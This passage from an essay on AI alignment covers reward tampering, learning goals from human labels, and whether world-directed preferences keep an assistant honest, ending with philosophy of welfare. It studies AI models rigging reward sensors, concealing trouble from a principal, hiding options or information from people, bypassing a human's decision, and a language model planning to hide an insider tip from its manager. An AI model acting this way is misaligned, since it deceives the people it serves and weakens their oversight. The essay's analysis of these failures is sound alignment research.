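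But suppose it can also rig its reward sensor to always read 1. If it loses and the sensor reads 1, only the second utility function fits. The AI will then be certain that losing is worth 1, so it plans to lose and rig the sensor. It has treated a reading it faked as evidence of what the judge wants. Everitt and Hutter prove that this always happens without further restrictions. After a reward of *r*, only the utility functions that give the current state a value of *r* are still possible, so the state's expected utility is also *r*, and the AI behaves exactly like one that maximizes reward.

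They therefore restrict which actions the AI may take. For every state that an action might lead to, the AI makes two predictions. One is how likely it is to observe each reward there. The other is how likely each reward is to be correct, given its current beliefs about the utility function. It may take the action only if the two predictions match. In the chess example, the AI is certain to observe a reward of 1 if it loses with a fixed sensor, but it thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that this reward would be correct, so it may not take that action. With this restriction, the value of an action reduces to

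Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*),

where *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, *C*(*u*) is the AI's credence in utility function *u* before it acts, and the sum runs over all states and utility functions. The reward has dropped out.

Any action that passes the test leaves the AI's average belief about the utility function unchanged. Reports likewise leave a Bayesian principal's average belief unchanged if she knows her assistant's policy, but here the beliefs are the AI's own. The AI can still learn from rewards, as long as it can't predict which way they will move its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't tell you whether there is milk inside, though seeing milk should. Rigging the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look.

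The designers tested the scheme in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four settings of the reward sensor. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent always chose the setting that showed the highest reward. The restricted agent maximized utility within the actions open to it, which included no tampering under most configurations of the simulation. The designers had to tell it about two states in which the sensor was sure to be working, so that it could infer how likely each of ten candidate utility functions was.

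Real designers would also need some untampered cases like these, and a list of candidate utility functions that includes roughly the right one. The results cover only a single action followed by a single reward. For an assistant that writes reports, the most important simplification is that the judge never makes mistakes. She sees the true state of the board, and tampering can happen only between her and the AI.

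If a false letter leads the owner of the reserve fund to approve of an empty fund, the reward is wrong before it reaches the sensor. The restriction might still prevent this, because the assistant would predict a reward of 10 for an empty fund while its beliefs about her values would put the correct reward at 0. But this works only if the assistant assigns low probability to utility functions that value her approval in itself. Everitt and Hutter discuss a similar case, a utility function that values whatever the sensor shows. Since the sensor is part of the world, this is a function of the state of the world, and no reading could count as evidence against it.

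### An apricot on a plate

Suppose we want a robot to put one apricot on a plate. The robot receives video from a camera pointed at the room, and a reward whenever a person watching presses a button to signal that the apricot is there. As long as she presses it only when there is a real apricot on the plate, a robot whose goal is to put it there behaves the same as a robot whose goal is to get the button pressed. A more capable robot might be able to press the button itself or put a screen in front of the camera. Its training can't have determined which goal it has, because both goals earned the same rewards.

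A second sensor that reports tampering with the button helps only until the robot can tamper with that sensor too. One way to test whether the robot has learned the right goal would be to give it new abilities in stages. In the early stages, the robot would receive an extra signal whenever it earned its reward with a fake apricot. Later the signal would stop, but the robot would keep gaining abilities, including some that made faking easier. The training would have worked if the robot used its new abilities to produce real apricots.

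Even this result would have two explanations. The robot might want an apricot on the plate, or it might have learned only not to tamper with the button. If somebody else interfered with the button, the first kind of robot would carry on as before, but the second might follow the corrupted signal.

The general problem of giving an AI goals about its surroundings when it learns only through its senses is called the problem of *environmental goals*. Model-based utility doesn't solve it, because someone still has to specify which part of the model the utility depends on. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* suggests that designers could specify a person, for example, by name, address, physical description and pictures, and assumes the AI has an algorithm for finding the match. *Half-baked idea*, a LessWrong post that proposes a method for learning environmental goals, asks whether this ignores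 the main problem. Hibbard does acknowledge part of the problem, warning that a description may match nothing and leave the AI without a usable goal, but he says little about the more dangerous case in which the description matches the wrong thing.

### What people label as a bridge

Demski considers an AI that first learns a model of the world by making predictions, without pursuing a goal. People then show it examples of bridge-building and of other things, and it learns which states of its model count as building a bridge. If the AI thinks of a new way to fool its camera, it can reject the idea because no bridge would result. If its understanding of physics changes, it can use the same examples to relearn the category in the new terms.

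The weakness is that people supplied the labels, so the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "what people labeled as building a bridge" will always fit at least as well as the intended meaning. Adding more examples of fakes doesn't help, because a video of a bridge labeled "not a bridge" fits both hypotheses, and people can't give the same example a different label for each. A commenter on *Stable Pointers to Value II* says that an AI might learn to want whatever causes people to apply the label, and then create stimuli that would hack their brains.

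The two hypotheses fit equally well if the people are always right, but the wrong one fits better when they make mistakes. Suppose an assistant learns what a "sound" fund is from 100 years that the owner has labeled, and false reports fooled her in two of them. "The fund could pay out" agrees with 98 of her labels, while "the owner believed the fund could pay out" agrees with all 100. If the assistant assumes that each label has a 5 percent chance of being a slip, the labels are (0.95/0.05)² = 361 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. The assistant will then favor the second hypothesis unless it initially considered the first at least 361 times as likely.

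Many learning methods favor simple hypotheses, so they might favor a goal about a bank balance over one about what a person would believe, which is usually more complicated to describe. But an AI that deals with people all day needs a good model of their beliefs anyway, so referring to that model may add little complexity.

The assistant could also stop treating the owner's errors as random. If it knew what she had seen in those two years, it could explain her labels as honest mistakes about whether the fund could pay out. The two hypotheses would then be equally well supported again. This approach would require an accurate model of her beliefs, and Lang and colleagues proved that even a perfect one can leave her values ambiguous.

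Demski suggests asking people about made-up cases as well as real ones. A case could describe a world in which someone builds a bridge and no human is there to evaluate it. If people say this counts as building a bridge, the AI can discard the hypothesis about labels. For the reserve fund, the assistant might ask the owner about a year in which the fund is empty and she never finds out. If she calls that a bad year, she values something besides her own beliefs.

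Because her answer is itself a label, the assistant could still settle on a version of the wrong hypothesis, that she values whatever she would approve of if someone described the case to her fully. That is a much better target than what she believes after reading a misleading letter, but her approval would depend on how the assistant describes the case. Demski points out that the AI would have to explain its models in terms people can understand, which he treats as a separate hard problem.

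### Values that refer to the principal's own model

Even if the assistant has learned that the owner wants the fund to be sound, not just to seem sound, it still has to find out what "sound" refers to. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that this is the harder part. Most of the things people value are *latent variables*, which they infer rather than observe. Our eyes receive light, and our minds infer trees, cars and other people from it. We may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out whether they are. We can even value the happiness of people we will never think about, because a decision only requires us to consider the parts of the world it affects.

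An AI can't infer these values directly from what people do. Someone's choices depend on her estimates of the latent variables, which may be wrong, and the AI can't learn from her choices how much she values things they don't affect. The AI also has no direct access to her model of the world. If it adopted that model, it would take on her errors and predict badly, but a better model may lack the variables she cares about.

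Ghosts are an extreme example of this, but there are ordinary ones. The owner may picture her reserve as a pile of cash in the bank's vault, when she actually has only a claim on the bank. The claim's worth depends on loans, regulations and guarantees she has never heard of. Most people would say she wants to be able to get her money out, and that the pile was only her way of imagining this. An AI needs some way to reach the same conclusion, and in less familiar cases people might disagree about what to conclude.

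Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions, instead of pictures of possible worlds, doesn't avoid the difficulty. Wentworth objects that people can't work out all the effects of an action, that their models of the world may predict those effects wrongly, and that some actions may not fit into their models at all. For example, someone from a premodern society would have had no way to think about genetic engineering.

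A related design, the *approval-directed agent*, picks each action by how much people would approve of it. It doesn't plan ahead to increase their approval later, so it has no motive to deceive them for that purpose. But Demski doubts that such a system could compete with ones that plan ahead, and he asks how anyone could trust what it has learned about people's judgments. The agent will also make mistakes wherever the principal misjudges what an action would do.

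### Finding the right part of the model

The problem would be easier if different minds tended to divide up the world in the same way, and Wentworth thinks they sometimes do. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you something about the others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice this pattern, because it helps with prediction. If most human concepts are like "tree," a capable AI will probably have a counterpart for each of them. Concepts like "ghost" won't have one, and the AI should report that it found no match instead of settling for the nearest thing.

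*Half-baked idea* suggests a way to find the counterparts without assuming that all minds converge. Imagine an AI that watches a room full of animals through a camera. The shapes in the video have certain sizes and move continuously at certain speeds. The AI looks for the model of the world that contains the most objects with these properties. It would choose a model that includes real animals over one in which only the pixels move like this, because the world contains many more such objects than appear on camera. The post argues that this would usually pick out the things people care about, since people mostly care about objects they can handle through ordinary activities such as walking and carrying.

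The post acknowledges that the AI could fill its model with imaginary animals unless something limits the model's complexity, but doesn't specify a limit. A commenter objects that the listed properties might also fit atoms or individual cells. The commenter adds that the method leaves most of the work to whoever writes the list, and that an AI would need to communicate a good deal with people to learn to assign such properties in ways they would accept. Nobody could write such a list for a "sound fund," which has no size or speed.

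Language is a more promising route to abstract concepts. An AI trained on human writing has learned a lot about what people mean by "a sound fund" and could presumably find the corresponding variables in its own model. Lang and Forré's proposal for modeling raters' beliefs relies on a similar idea.

This has two difficulties. First, the AI's concept may leave out things that people take for granted. For example, an efficient abstract concept of a fusion power plant might omit the safety rules. Second, as Bostrom argued about instructions to make people happy, an AI can know what someone means without having any motive to do it. An AI trained to maximize button presses might understand exactly what kind of power plant a person wants in return for pressing the button, and still give her a design with a defect she won't notice until she has pressed it. Making sure that the AI has the right concept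 doesn't connect its goal to that concept, and training signals that depend on button presses can't reliably make the connection. Researchers have also tried to extract what a model knows directly from its internal activity, which would reduce the need to rely on what people can see.

Another proposal concerns whose beliefs the AI should use. It could adopt the principal's starting beliefs together with her utility function, and then update those beliefs on everything that the AI itself observes. Its target would be the highest value of

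Σ *B*(*h* | *e*) × *u*(*h*),

where *e* is the AI's evidence and *B* is the probability that the principal would give to the history *h* if she had that evidence. This looks like the judged outcome, but the judgment rests on what the AI knows and not on what it has told her. A false letter doesn't raise the sum by fooling her, because the AI's evidence includes the fact that the letter is false. Her values also keep their meaning, since the calculation stays within her own way of describing the world.

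However, no one knows what the owner would believe if she had the AI's evidence, and people's real beliefs are too inconsistent to serve as *B* without correction. Supporters of the idea therefore want the AI to use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection. They make a similar suggestion for goals that involve things that don't exist, such as ghosts. People have often discovered that something they valued wasn't real, and an AI could learn how they think such discoveries should change their goals. The AI would have to learn this from people too, so its evidence about how to correct their beliefs would come through the same senses and labels as its other evidence.

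## Whether preferences over world histories keep an AI honest

An AI that serves its principal's preferences about the world gains nothing from her false beliefs as such. But serving preferences over actual world histories is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty without qualification. Designers would like it to be sufficient, because then choosing the right target would be enough to prevent deception.

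### Honest assistants that don't care about the world

An assistant can be honest with the owner of the reserve fund even if it cares only about her judgment. If she knows its policy and reasons by Bayes' rule, her judgment is right on average, so the assistant gains nothing by lying.

Being hard to fool protects her less well against an AI that wants something else. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI that sees a string of ones and zeros and sends signals about it to a human who doesn't see it. She wants to guess as many digits correctly as possible, while the AI wants her to guess "one" as often as possible. She reasons perfectly and knows how the AI chooses its signals.

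Suppose an adviser earns a commission whenever his client buys an investment, and 30 percent of investments are good. Without advice she never buys, which is the right decision 70 percent of the time. The adviser recommends every good investment and three in seven of the bad ones. Half of his recommendations are then good, so buying them is no worse than declining. If she follows them, she buys 60 percent of the time and is still right only 70 percent of the time, even though the adviser knows which investments are good and her beliefs are accurate throughout. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when an AI signals in its own best interest, its principal does at most 1.5 times as well as she would by guessing without it. If the digits are independent of each other, she does no better at all.

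An AI can be honest without world-directed preferences if someone can write and enforce a separate rule that produces honesty. Suppose the fund's assistant aims at its principal's approval, but a rule makes it send the principal the bank records every year, good or bad. The principal's approval then depends on the fund's real condition, so the assistant does the work and the principal learns the truth, although the assistant cares about neither.

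### Deceiving the principal for the sake of the fund

Now suppose the assistant does care about the fund, and the fund gets into trouble in June. If the assistant tells the principal, she will sell what is left and end up with 2. If it doesn't tell her, it can restore the fund to 6 by December. A utility function over final states scores concealment 4 points higher than disclosure.

This is *instrumental deception*, which is deceiving someone to bring about an outcome that the agent values for other reasons. The assistant doesn't value the principal's false belief, and it would be just as content to tell her about the trouble if she then left the investments alone. An assistant that aimed at approval would hide the trouble even if the fund were beyond rescue. So the world-directed target removes many occasions for lying, but it also adds some. If the principal would top up the fund on hearing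 that it was nearly empty, an assistant that cared about the fund might understate the balance, which an approval-seeking assistant would have no reason to do.

The figure of 6 is the assistant's own estimate. Its plan might have a 60 percent chance of restoring the fund to 10 and a 40 percent chance of losing everything. If the real chance of success is below 20 percent, the principal would do better to sell. She can't correct the estimate, because she doesn't know there is a plan.

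*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a small game in which the agent's utility also has no term for beliefs. The agent is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it can defend its position or retreat. It gets 2 points if its opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The opponent wants to attack only weak agents, but sees only whether the agent defends. A weak agent that retreats reveals its weakness and scores 1, while one that defends avoids attack and scores 2. The agent therefore does best by always defending, which hides its weakness when it is weak.

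Language models have shown similar behavior in simulations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model to manage a stock portfolio, put it under pressure with a message about the company's poor results, and gave it an insider tip. When the model later reported to its manager, its written reasoning sometimes included a plan to leave out the tip and avoid suspicion. The lie protected the trade and the model's standing, and didn't depend on anyone rewarding the model for satisfying its manager.

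Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that such transcripts are weaker evidence than they seem. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, although nothing in the program selects the denial for its effect on anyone. The trading experiment also sampled the model's words with some randomness and supplied both the role and the pressure. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods, denying a trade that happened and admitting one that didn't. Only the denial protects the model's gains, so a model that favors it over the false admission is probably responding to what the lie achieves. In his own experiments on two families of models, some deceptive-looking behavior arose without a mechanism that selected statements for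 their effect. In other tests, what the recipient knew did affect the model's preference for misleading statements.

He also argues that a strategy supplied by a prompt or by training didn't originate in the model. That matters less to a principal. Every assistant gets its goals from somewhere, and one with the goal of restoring her fund has the same reason to conceal the trouble, whoever supplied that goal.

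### When knowing more makes someone worse off

It is odd that the principal does worse when she knows more. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. If *e* is the evidence and *a* the action she chooses, then

Σ *P*(*e*) × maxₐ E[*u* | *a*, *e*] ≥ maxₐ Σ *P*(*e*) × E[*u* | *a*, *e*].

On the left she sees the evidence and then picks the best action for it, while on the right she picks one action for all cases. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always ignore the evidence and take that same action.

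The theorem holds only if the decision-maker expects to revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best action, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms points out. His examples of failure are a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that will make him believe the opposite of what an experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who reasons correctly and then picks the worst option. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* adds that the decision-maker's choice must not change how likely the states of the world are, a condition that often fails when other people respond to what she does.

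If the principal reasoned well, shared the assistant's utility function and accepted its forecast, she would compare 2 with 6 and keep her investments. Since she sells, at least one of these conditions fails. She may be making a mistake out of panic, or she may know that she will need the money in August, when the rescue will be only half finished. The assistant can't tell which without talking to her, and if she does need the money then, its figure of 6 is wrong.

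### Assistants that share the human's goal

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an AI with exactly the right goal would ever limit what a human sees. In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI share a reward function that only the human knows, so the AI has to learn it from her. In the partially observable version, each also sees only part of the world. Emmons and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the most reward, and for the AI's best response to particular kinds of human.

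They call an action *observation interference* if the AI could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by adding noise, without knowing the true state. This standard comes from the statistician David Blackwell. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it is equivalent to every Bayesian decision-maker finding the first signal at least as useful, whatever the decision.

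The shared goal often makes the AI more open. In one example, an AI installs CUDA on a machine that doesn't keep logs, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she would lose 0.5 on average by running it, so she doesn't. If the AI turns logging on, she runs it only after a success and gains 0.5 on average. The AI therefore does best by revealing its failures. Lang and colleagues found that RLHF can instead train an installer to hide them. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the AI knows nothing the human doesn't, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference.

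When the AI does have private information, interference can be useful. In another example, the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions and picks one to install. Only the AI knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and it can influence her only by removing versions from the list. If four are available and one is compatible, she has a one-in-four chance of picking it at random from the full list, but she is certain to pick it if the AI removes the other three.

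She does better with a shorter list, but this is consistent with the theorem that free information never hurts if we consider the AI's whole policy. If she knew only that three versions were missing, she would have less information than the full list gives. But if she knows that the AI removes every incompatible version, the short list tells her what will work on her machine, which the full list wouldn't. Emmons and colleagues define a second kind of interference that compares whole policies instead of single actions, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without it. They describe this as an extension of the single-person theorem to people and AIs that cooperate.

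If the AI can send the human unlimited messages, it doesn't need to shorten the list, because it can tell her which version to install. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice, since reading messages takes effort and people and AIs sometimes misunderstand each other.

Their other two reasons for interference concern humans who don't respond in the ideal way. The first applies when the human simply picks the better of the options in front of her. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The AI will later choose a computer for her and needs to know whether she would prefer one built around graphics processors. It can make one of the two look like that type and see which she picks. She could have signaled her preference by a prearranged code, such as always choosing the first computer if she likes graphics processors,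 but few people would. This reason for interfering goes away if she and the AI can send each other messages, but not if only the AI can, because she is the one with the information.

The last reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the standard model of raters, in which a higher β means the human picks the better option more consistently. In one example, she has to pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The AI can show her the full manual, which gives both values, or a summary, which gives only the name of the better setting. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

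| How consistently she chooses | Average value with the full manual | Average value with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| β = 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |

At β = 1 the summary is slightly better, because the manual sometimes tells her that the difference is small, and in this model people choose more carelessly when less is at stake. At β = 0.5 the manual is better, because she makes so many mistakes that it helps to know when the choice is important. So an AI that misjudged how consistently she chooses could withhold the manual from someone who needed it. Emmons and colleagues also describe the manual as harder to understand, but the model doesn't represent its length or difficulty.

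*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) gives a general condition for this kind of case. When someone follows a fixed rule that isn't the best one, better data can hurt her if and only if her expected loss is not a concave function of the probabilities implied by the data. For someone who always chooses the best action, this function is concave, so better data never hurt her.

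| Why the AI interferes | Kind of human | What removes the need |
|---|---|---|
| To pass on what it knows | Responds optimally | Messages from the AI, or judging its whole policy |
| To find out what she wants | Picks the best option in front of her | Messages in both directions |
| To reduce her mistakes | Chooses with random errors | Better choices by the human |

To see how these motives trade off, Emmons and colleagues ran a computer simulation of a human choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes, one visible to the human and the other potentially visible to the AI, which could hide products from her. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five, effectively making the choice for her. When she chose more consistently, hiding products also kept her from using what she knew about them. An AI that had seen none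 of the attributes did best by hiding nothing.

These results are less reassuring for assistants that people might build. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which tackles larger assistance games, starts by assuming a fixed policy for the human and looks for the assistant's best response to it. The last two motives arise in this situation, where the human doesn't adapt to what the assistant does.

### Withholding the decision

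Concealing the fund's trouble also takes a decision away from the principal. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies when an AI that shares the human's goal would take a decision away from the human. In the game, the AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

In one example, the human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be old or new, and only she knows which it is. The AI has code that is equally likely to be written for the old system or the new one, and only the AI knows which. Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a loss of 5, while old code on the new system loses 1. If the AI always asks before running the code but can't say which kind it is, she will agree only if she has the new system, and the average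 result is 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

An AI that could tell her which code it had would do better still, averaging 2, because she would run the code only when it matched. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the AI can communicate everything it has seen, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always leaves the decision to her. More limited communication has less predictable effects, and one additional message can make the AI bypass her more often.

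Garber and colleagues also prove that more information never lowers the reward if both players respond optimally. But if the human ignores what she could infer from the AI's decision to consult her, giving her more information can make the result worse. An AI that shares her goal may then prefer to keep her less informed. They consider such a human fairly realistic, citing experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand thought only a step or two ahead about each other.

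An assistant with the right goal needs to consult the principal about the reserve fund only if she knows something relevant that it doesn't. An assistant that overestimates its knowledge will therefore consult her too rarely, even if it otherwise serves her preferences perfectly.

### Lying, concealing and interfering

A principal who wants honesty would probably accept a shortened list of software but object to silence about her fund. A causal definition of deception helps to explain the difference. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed it in 2023 in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, and Sahbane and colleagues restate it. An agent *S* deceives another agent *T* about a proposition if

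1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision,
2. *T* believes the proposition and it is false, and
3. *S* does not believe it.

Belief and intention are both defined here by behavior. *T* believes a proposition if *T* acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently on observing that it was false. *S* intends an outcome if *S* chose its policy to bring that outcome about. The test is whether *S* would be just as happy with some alternative policy if the outcome were guaranteed. In the fund's case, the assistant would be just as happy to tell the principal about the trouble if she were certain not to sell, so it intends her not to sell.

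| Case | Deception on this definition? |
|---|---|
| A letter says the fund is sound, to stop her selling | Yes, by lying |
| No letter arrives, so she assumes all is well and doesn't sell | Yes, by concealing |
| The assistant misreads the balance and reports it in good faith | No, because it believes what it reports |
| The software list is shorter, and she knows why | No, because she believes nothing false |
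| The AI shows her a correct summary instead of the manual | No, for the same reason |
| The AI disguises a computer to learn her preferences, and she is taken in | Yes, although it does this to help her |
| A false letter comforts her but affects no decision | No |

The definition requires intention, so it leaves out accidents. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome it has no influence over. Intentional deception can still have a kind motive, as it does with the disguised computer. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes white lies from malicious ones, and lies that state a falsehood from lies that leave out something important. Silence about the fund would count as a white lie by omission. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a narrower definition, under which a model deceives if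 it communicates the opposite of a truth available to it and doing so would serve its instructions. A rule based on that definition would allow the assistant to stay silent about the fund.

The last row of the table shows a gap in Ward's definition. A false letter sent only to make the principal feel better doesn't change what she does, so under this definition she doesn't believe it. Counting her approval as a decision would extend the definition to an assistant that lies for good ratings but not to one that lies only to improve her mood, though most people would call both deception.

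Ward's definition is also stricter than it looks because it ignores degrees of belief. In the game with strong and weak agents, the opponent knows that a tenth of the agents who defend are weak. It still counts as believing that a weak agent is strong, because it acts as if it had observed strength. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for interference because a human who knows the AI's policy can still assign accurate probabilities. Under Ward's definition, someone with accurate probabilities can still be deceived. Suppose a principal knows that silence means a 30 percent chance of trouble, and she keeps her investments. If there is trouble, and she would have sold had she known, she counts as deceived.

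All of these definitions are difficult to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that models' beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and depend much more on context. The test for belief requires changing what the model takes to be true and seeing whether its behavior changes, but changing the prompt may only lead it to play a role.

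### Putting a cost on being deceived

A utility function over histories can also count the months that the principal spent deceived. Suppose those months lower the value of the history by *d*. Concealment is then worth 6 − *d* and disclosure is still worth 2, so the assistant should tell her if *d* is greater than 4. Confessing in December wouldn't undo the reduction, because the history would still include the months of deception.

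How much she minds being deceived might depend on how long the deception lasts. If she minds each month of it by 0.8, the total for a six-month rescue is 4.8, and the assistant should tell her at once. For a four-month rescue, the total would be only 3.2, and the assistant would do better to deceive her.

The assistant may not know *d*. If it thinks her *d* is equally likely to be 10 or 0, the expected value of *d* is 5 and it should disclose. It could ask her, but asking for the first time in June would alarm her. A better time is when she hires it, because a question it asks every principal reveals nothing about the fund. A principal who would rather not hear about temporary losses can then say so, and she will know that the assistant's silence might mean there is one.

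However large *d* is, larger stakes can outweigh it. If the amounts were 200 and 600 instead of 2 and 6, *d* would have to exceed 400. *d* could grow with the stakes, since people presumably mind deception more when it involves large sums. But it would have to grow at least as fast as the gains from concealment, including gains to other people, and a dislike of deception doesn't guarantee that.

### Honesty as a constraint

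A designer could instead make honesty a constraint, so that the assistant chooses the best policy among those that don't deceive the principal. The assistant would then tell her about the trouble even if concealing it would gain 400 points rather than 4.

The case for this rests partly on the fact that the assistant can make mistakes. It alone estimates the gain from deceiving her, and she can't check the estimate without learning the secret. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained almost always described its harmful advice as good for the user. An assistant that is allowed to deceive people when the benefit is large enough could deceive them when it isn't, simply by overestimating the benefit.

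An assistant that conceals trouble only when a lot is at stake also gives its principal reason to doubt its good news just when she most needs to rely on it.

A utility function can include a constraint by ranking outcomes by honesty first and using everything else only to break ties. Such a function is *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no amount of the lesser good makes up for any loss of the greater one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities of this kind in AI. Applied to honesty, they would cause trouble if the assistant tried to minimize the chance that the principal was deceived. The smallest reduction in that chance would outrank the fund, so the assistant might spend all year perfecting its letters. It might also lie to her once to prevent someone else from deceiving her twice. A constraint on the assistant's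 own policies has neither effect.

Sahbane and colleagues tested two constraints in small games. Their own method, called *shielding*, starts with a policy known to be honest. Whenever training finds a policy that scores higher, a program checks it against the causal definition in every possible situation and adopts it only if it never deceives. The other constraint removes the agent's ability to influence the other player's decision during training, so the agent can't learn to exploit that influence.

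In the game with strong and weak agents, both methods produced the best honest policy. In a second game, the agent sees a number that the other player has to guess. It usually earns points when the guess is right, but one time in ten it can earn more from a particular wrong guess. With shielding, the agent always reported the true number. The alternative prevents all influence, including teaching and advice as well as deception. The agent learned nothing with it, because influencing the other player was its only way of earning points.

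Shielding also requires an honest policy to start from and a list of every possible situation, and an assistant that writes letters has no such list. The experiments kept the other player's strategy fixed, but the assistant's principal changes how she reads its letters.

Constraints also face objections of principle. The most obvious is that the principal ends up with 2 when she could have had 6. If she would have wanted the money more than the truth, a constraint that ignores this replaces her preference with the designer's. Letting her waive the constraint in advance answers the objection only if she has thought about the matter, and most people won't have. Many people would also think it wrong to tell the truth when a lie to one person would save several lives, but an absolute constraint would still require it. If the constraint applied only to deceiving the principal, the assistant could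 at least mislead a thief who phoned to ask where she keeps her valuables.

A constraint also prevents only what its definition of deception covers. An assistant that still gains 4 points from the principal's ignorance will look for a permitted way to keep her ignorant. If the rule forbids false statements, it can say nothing or praise last year's returns. If the rule forbids deception as Ward and colleagues define it, the assistant doesn't count as deceiving her when it believes the falsehood itself, so it has a reason to read only the encouraging bank statements before writing to her. A penalty of *d* has the same loopholes. With either approach, a sensible designer would also try to reduce what the assistant gains from her ignorance, for example by having it give her its forecast along with the bad news, so that she is less likely to sell in a panic.

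## Which preferences about the world should count

So far, the owner of the reserve fund has wanted a sound fund and, in some versions, honest letters about it. Real people also have preferences about strangers, distant places and what happens after they die. These preferences can be satisfied or frustrated without the person finding out. This is the main difficulty for the view that people are better off when they get what they want, since it seems strange that an event could improve your life without your noticing. It also matters for an AI that serves world-directed preferences, because its principal could not feel or check the results of some of its work.

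### The stranger who recovers

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes meeting a stranger who has a disease that people believe is fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger recovers, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. On the Unrestricted Desire-Fulfilment Theory, getting anything you want makes your life go better, so the recovery benefits Parfit. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

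Philosophers call this case the stranger on the train. This version doesn't mention a train, but Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, traces that detail to an earlier part of the same book. He calls the difficulty the problem of remote desires and says it still has no generally accepted solution. In Shelly Kagan's more extreme version, someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it happens to be prime.

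Both examples are about what is good for the person who has the desire. Neither casts doubt on whether Parfit wants the stranger to recover. An AI that helped the stranger on Parfit's behalf would be doing what Parfit wants, even if Parfit didn't benefit. If the AI aimed at Parfit's satisfaction instead, it could send him a letter announcing the recovery without helping the stranger.

### What has to enter experience

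In *Happiness* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), James Griffin discusses the *experience requirement*, the principle that nothing improves a person's life unless it enters their experience. He attributes it to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. The requirement explains why the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit, but it also rules out as benefits some things that many people want for themselves, such as fame after death or a good reputation among people they will never know about.

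Dropping the experience requirement seems to let in too many desires. Griffin wants people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but he doesn't think their flourishing will retroactively improve his life. He suggests that a list of what makes lives better, such as happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and close relationships, could exclude remote desires like this one without requiring that benefits be experienced. The flourishing of distant successors would not fit any item on the list.

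If experience isn't all that matters, the facts themselves or the person's knowledge of them could matter too. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, separates these two possibilities by comparing lives that differ in whether someone gets what she wants and whether she knows it. The table applies a similar comparison to the reserve fund and adds two theories that also depend on what the owner believes.

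| What is good for the owner | When her life goes well | After a failure, what the assistant gains by |
|---|---|---|
| Getting what she wants | The fund is sound, whatever she believes | Neither truth nor deception |
| Knowing the facts | She knows how the fund is doing, good or bad | Telling her |
| Believing she has what she wants | She thinks the fund is sound | Deceiving her |
| Getting what she wants and knowing it | The fund is sound and she knows it | Neither truth nor deception |

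The last theory requires contact with reality for every benefit, but an assistant that followed it would still have a reason to report every success and no reason to report a failure.

### Desires about one's own life

Parfit's solution, which he calls the *Success Theory*, is to count only desires about one's own life. On this view, if someone strongly wants other people not to deceive them, that desire is about their own life, so deception is bad for them even if they never discover it.

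It is harder to tell which preferences are about someone's own life when they involve other people. Parfit imagines that he is an exile who can't communicate with his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the Success Theory implies that this isn't bad for him, because his wish that their lives go well is about them. But if their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, his own life has gone worse, because he wanted to be a successful parent. Rewording his wish as a desire to live the life of someone whose children do well doesn't make the avalanche bad for him. When Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later cut his cheek, but nothing has really happened to Confucius. Parfit thinks the reworded desire is about the exile's life only in this empty sense.

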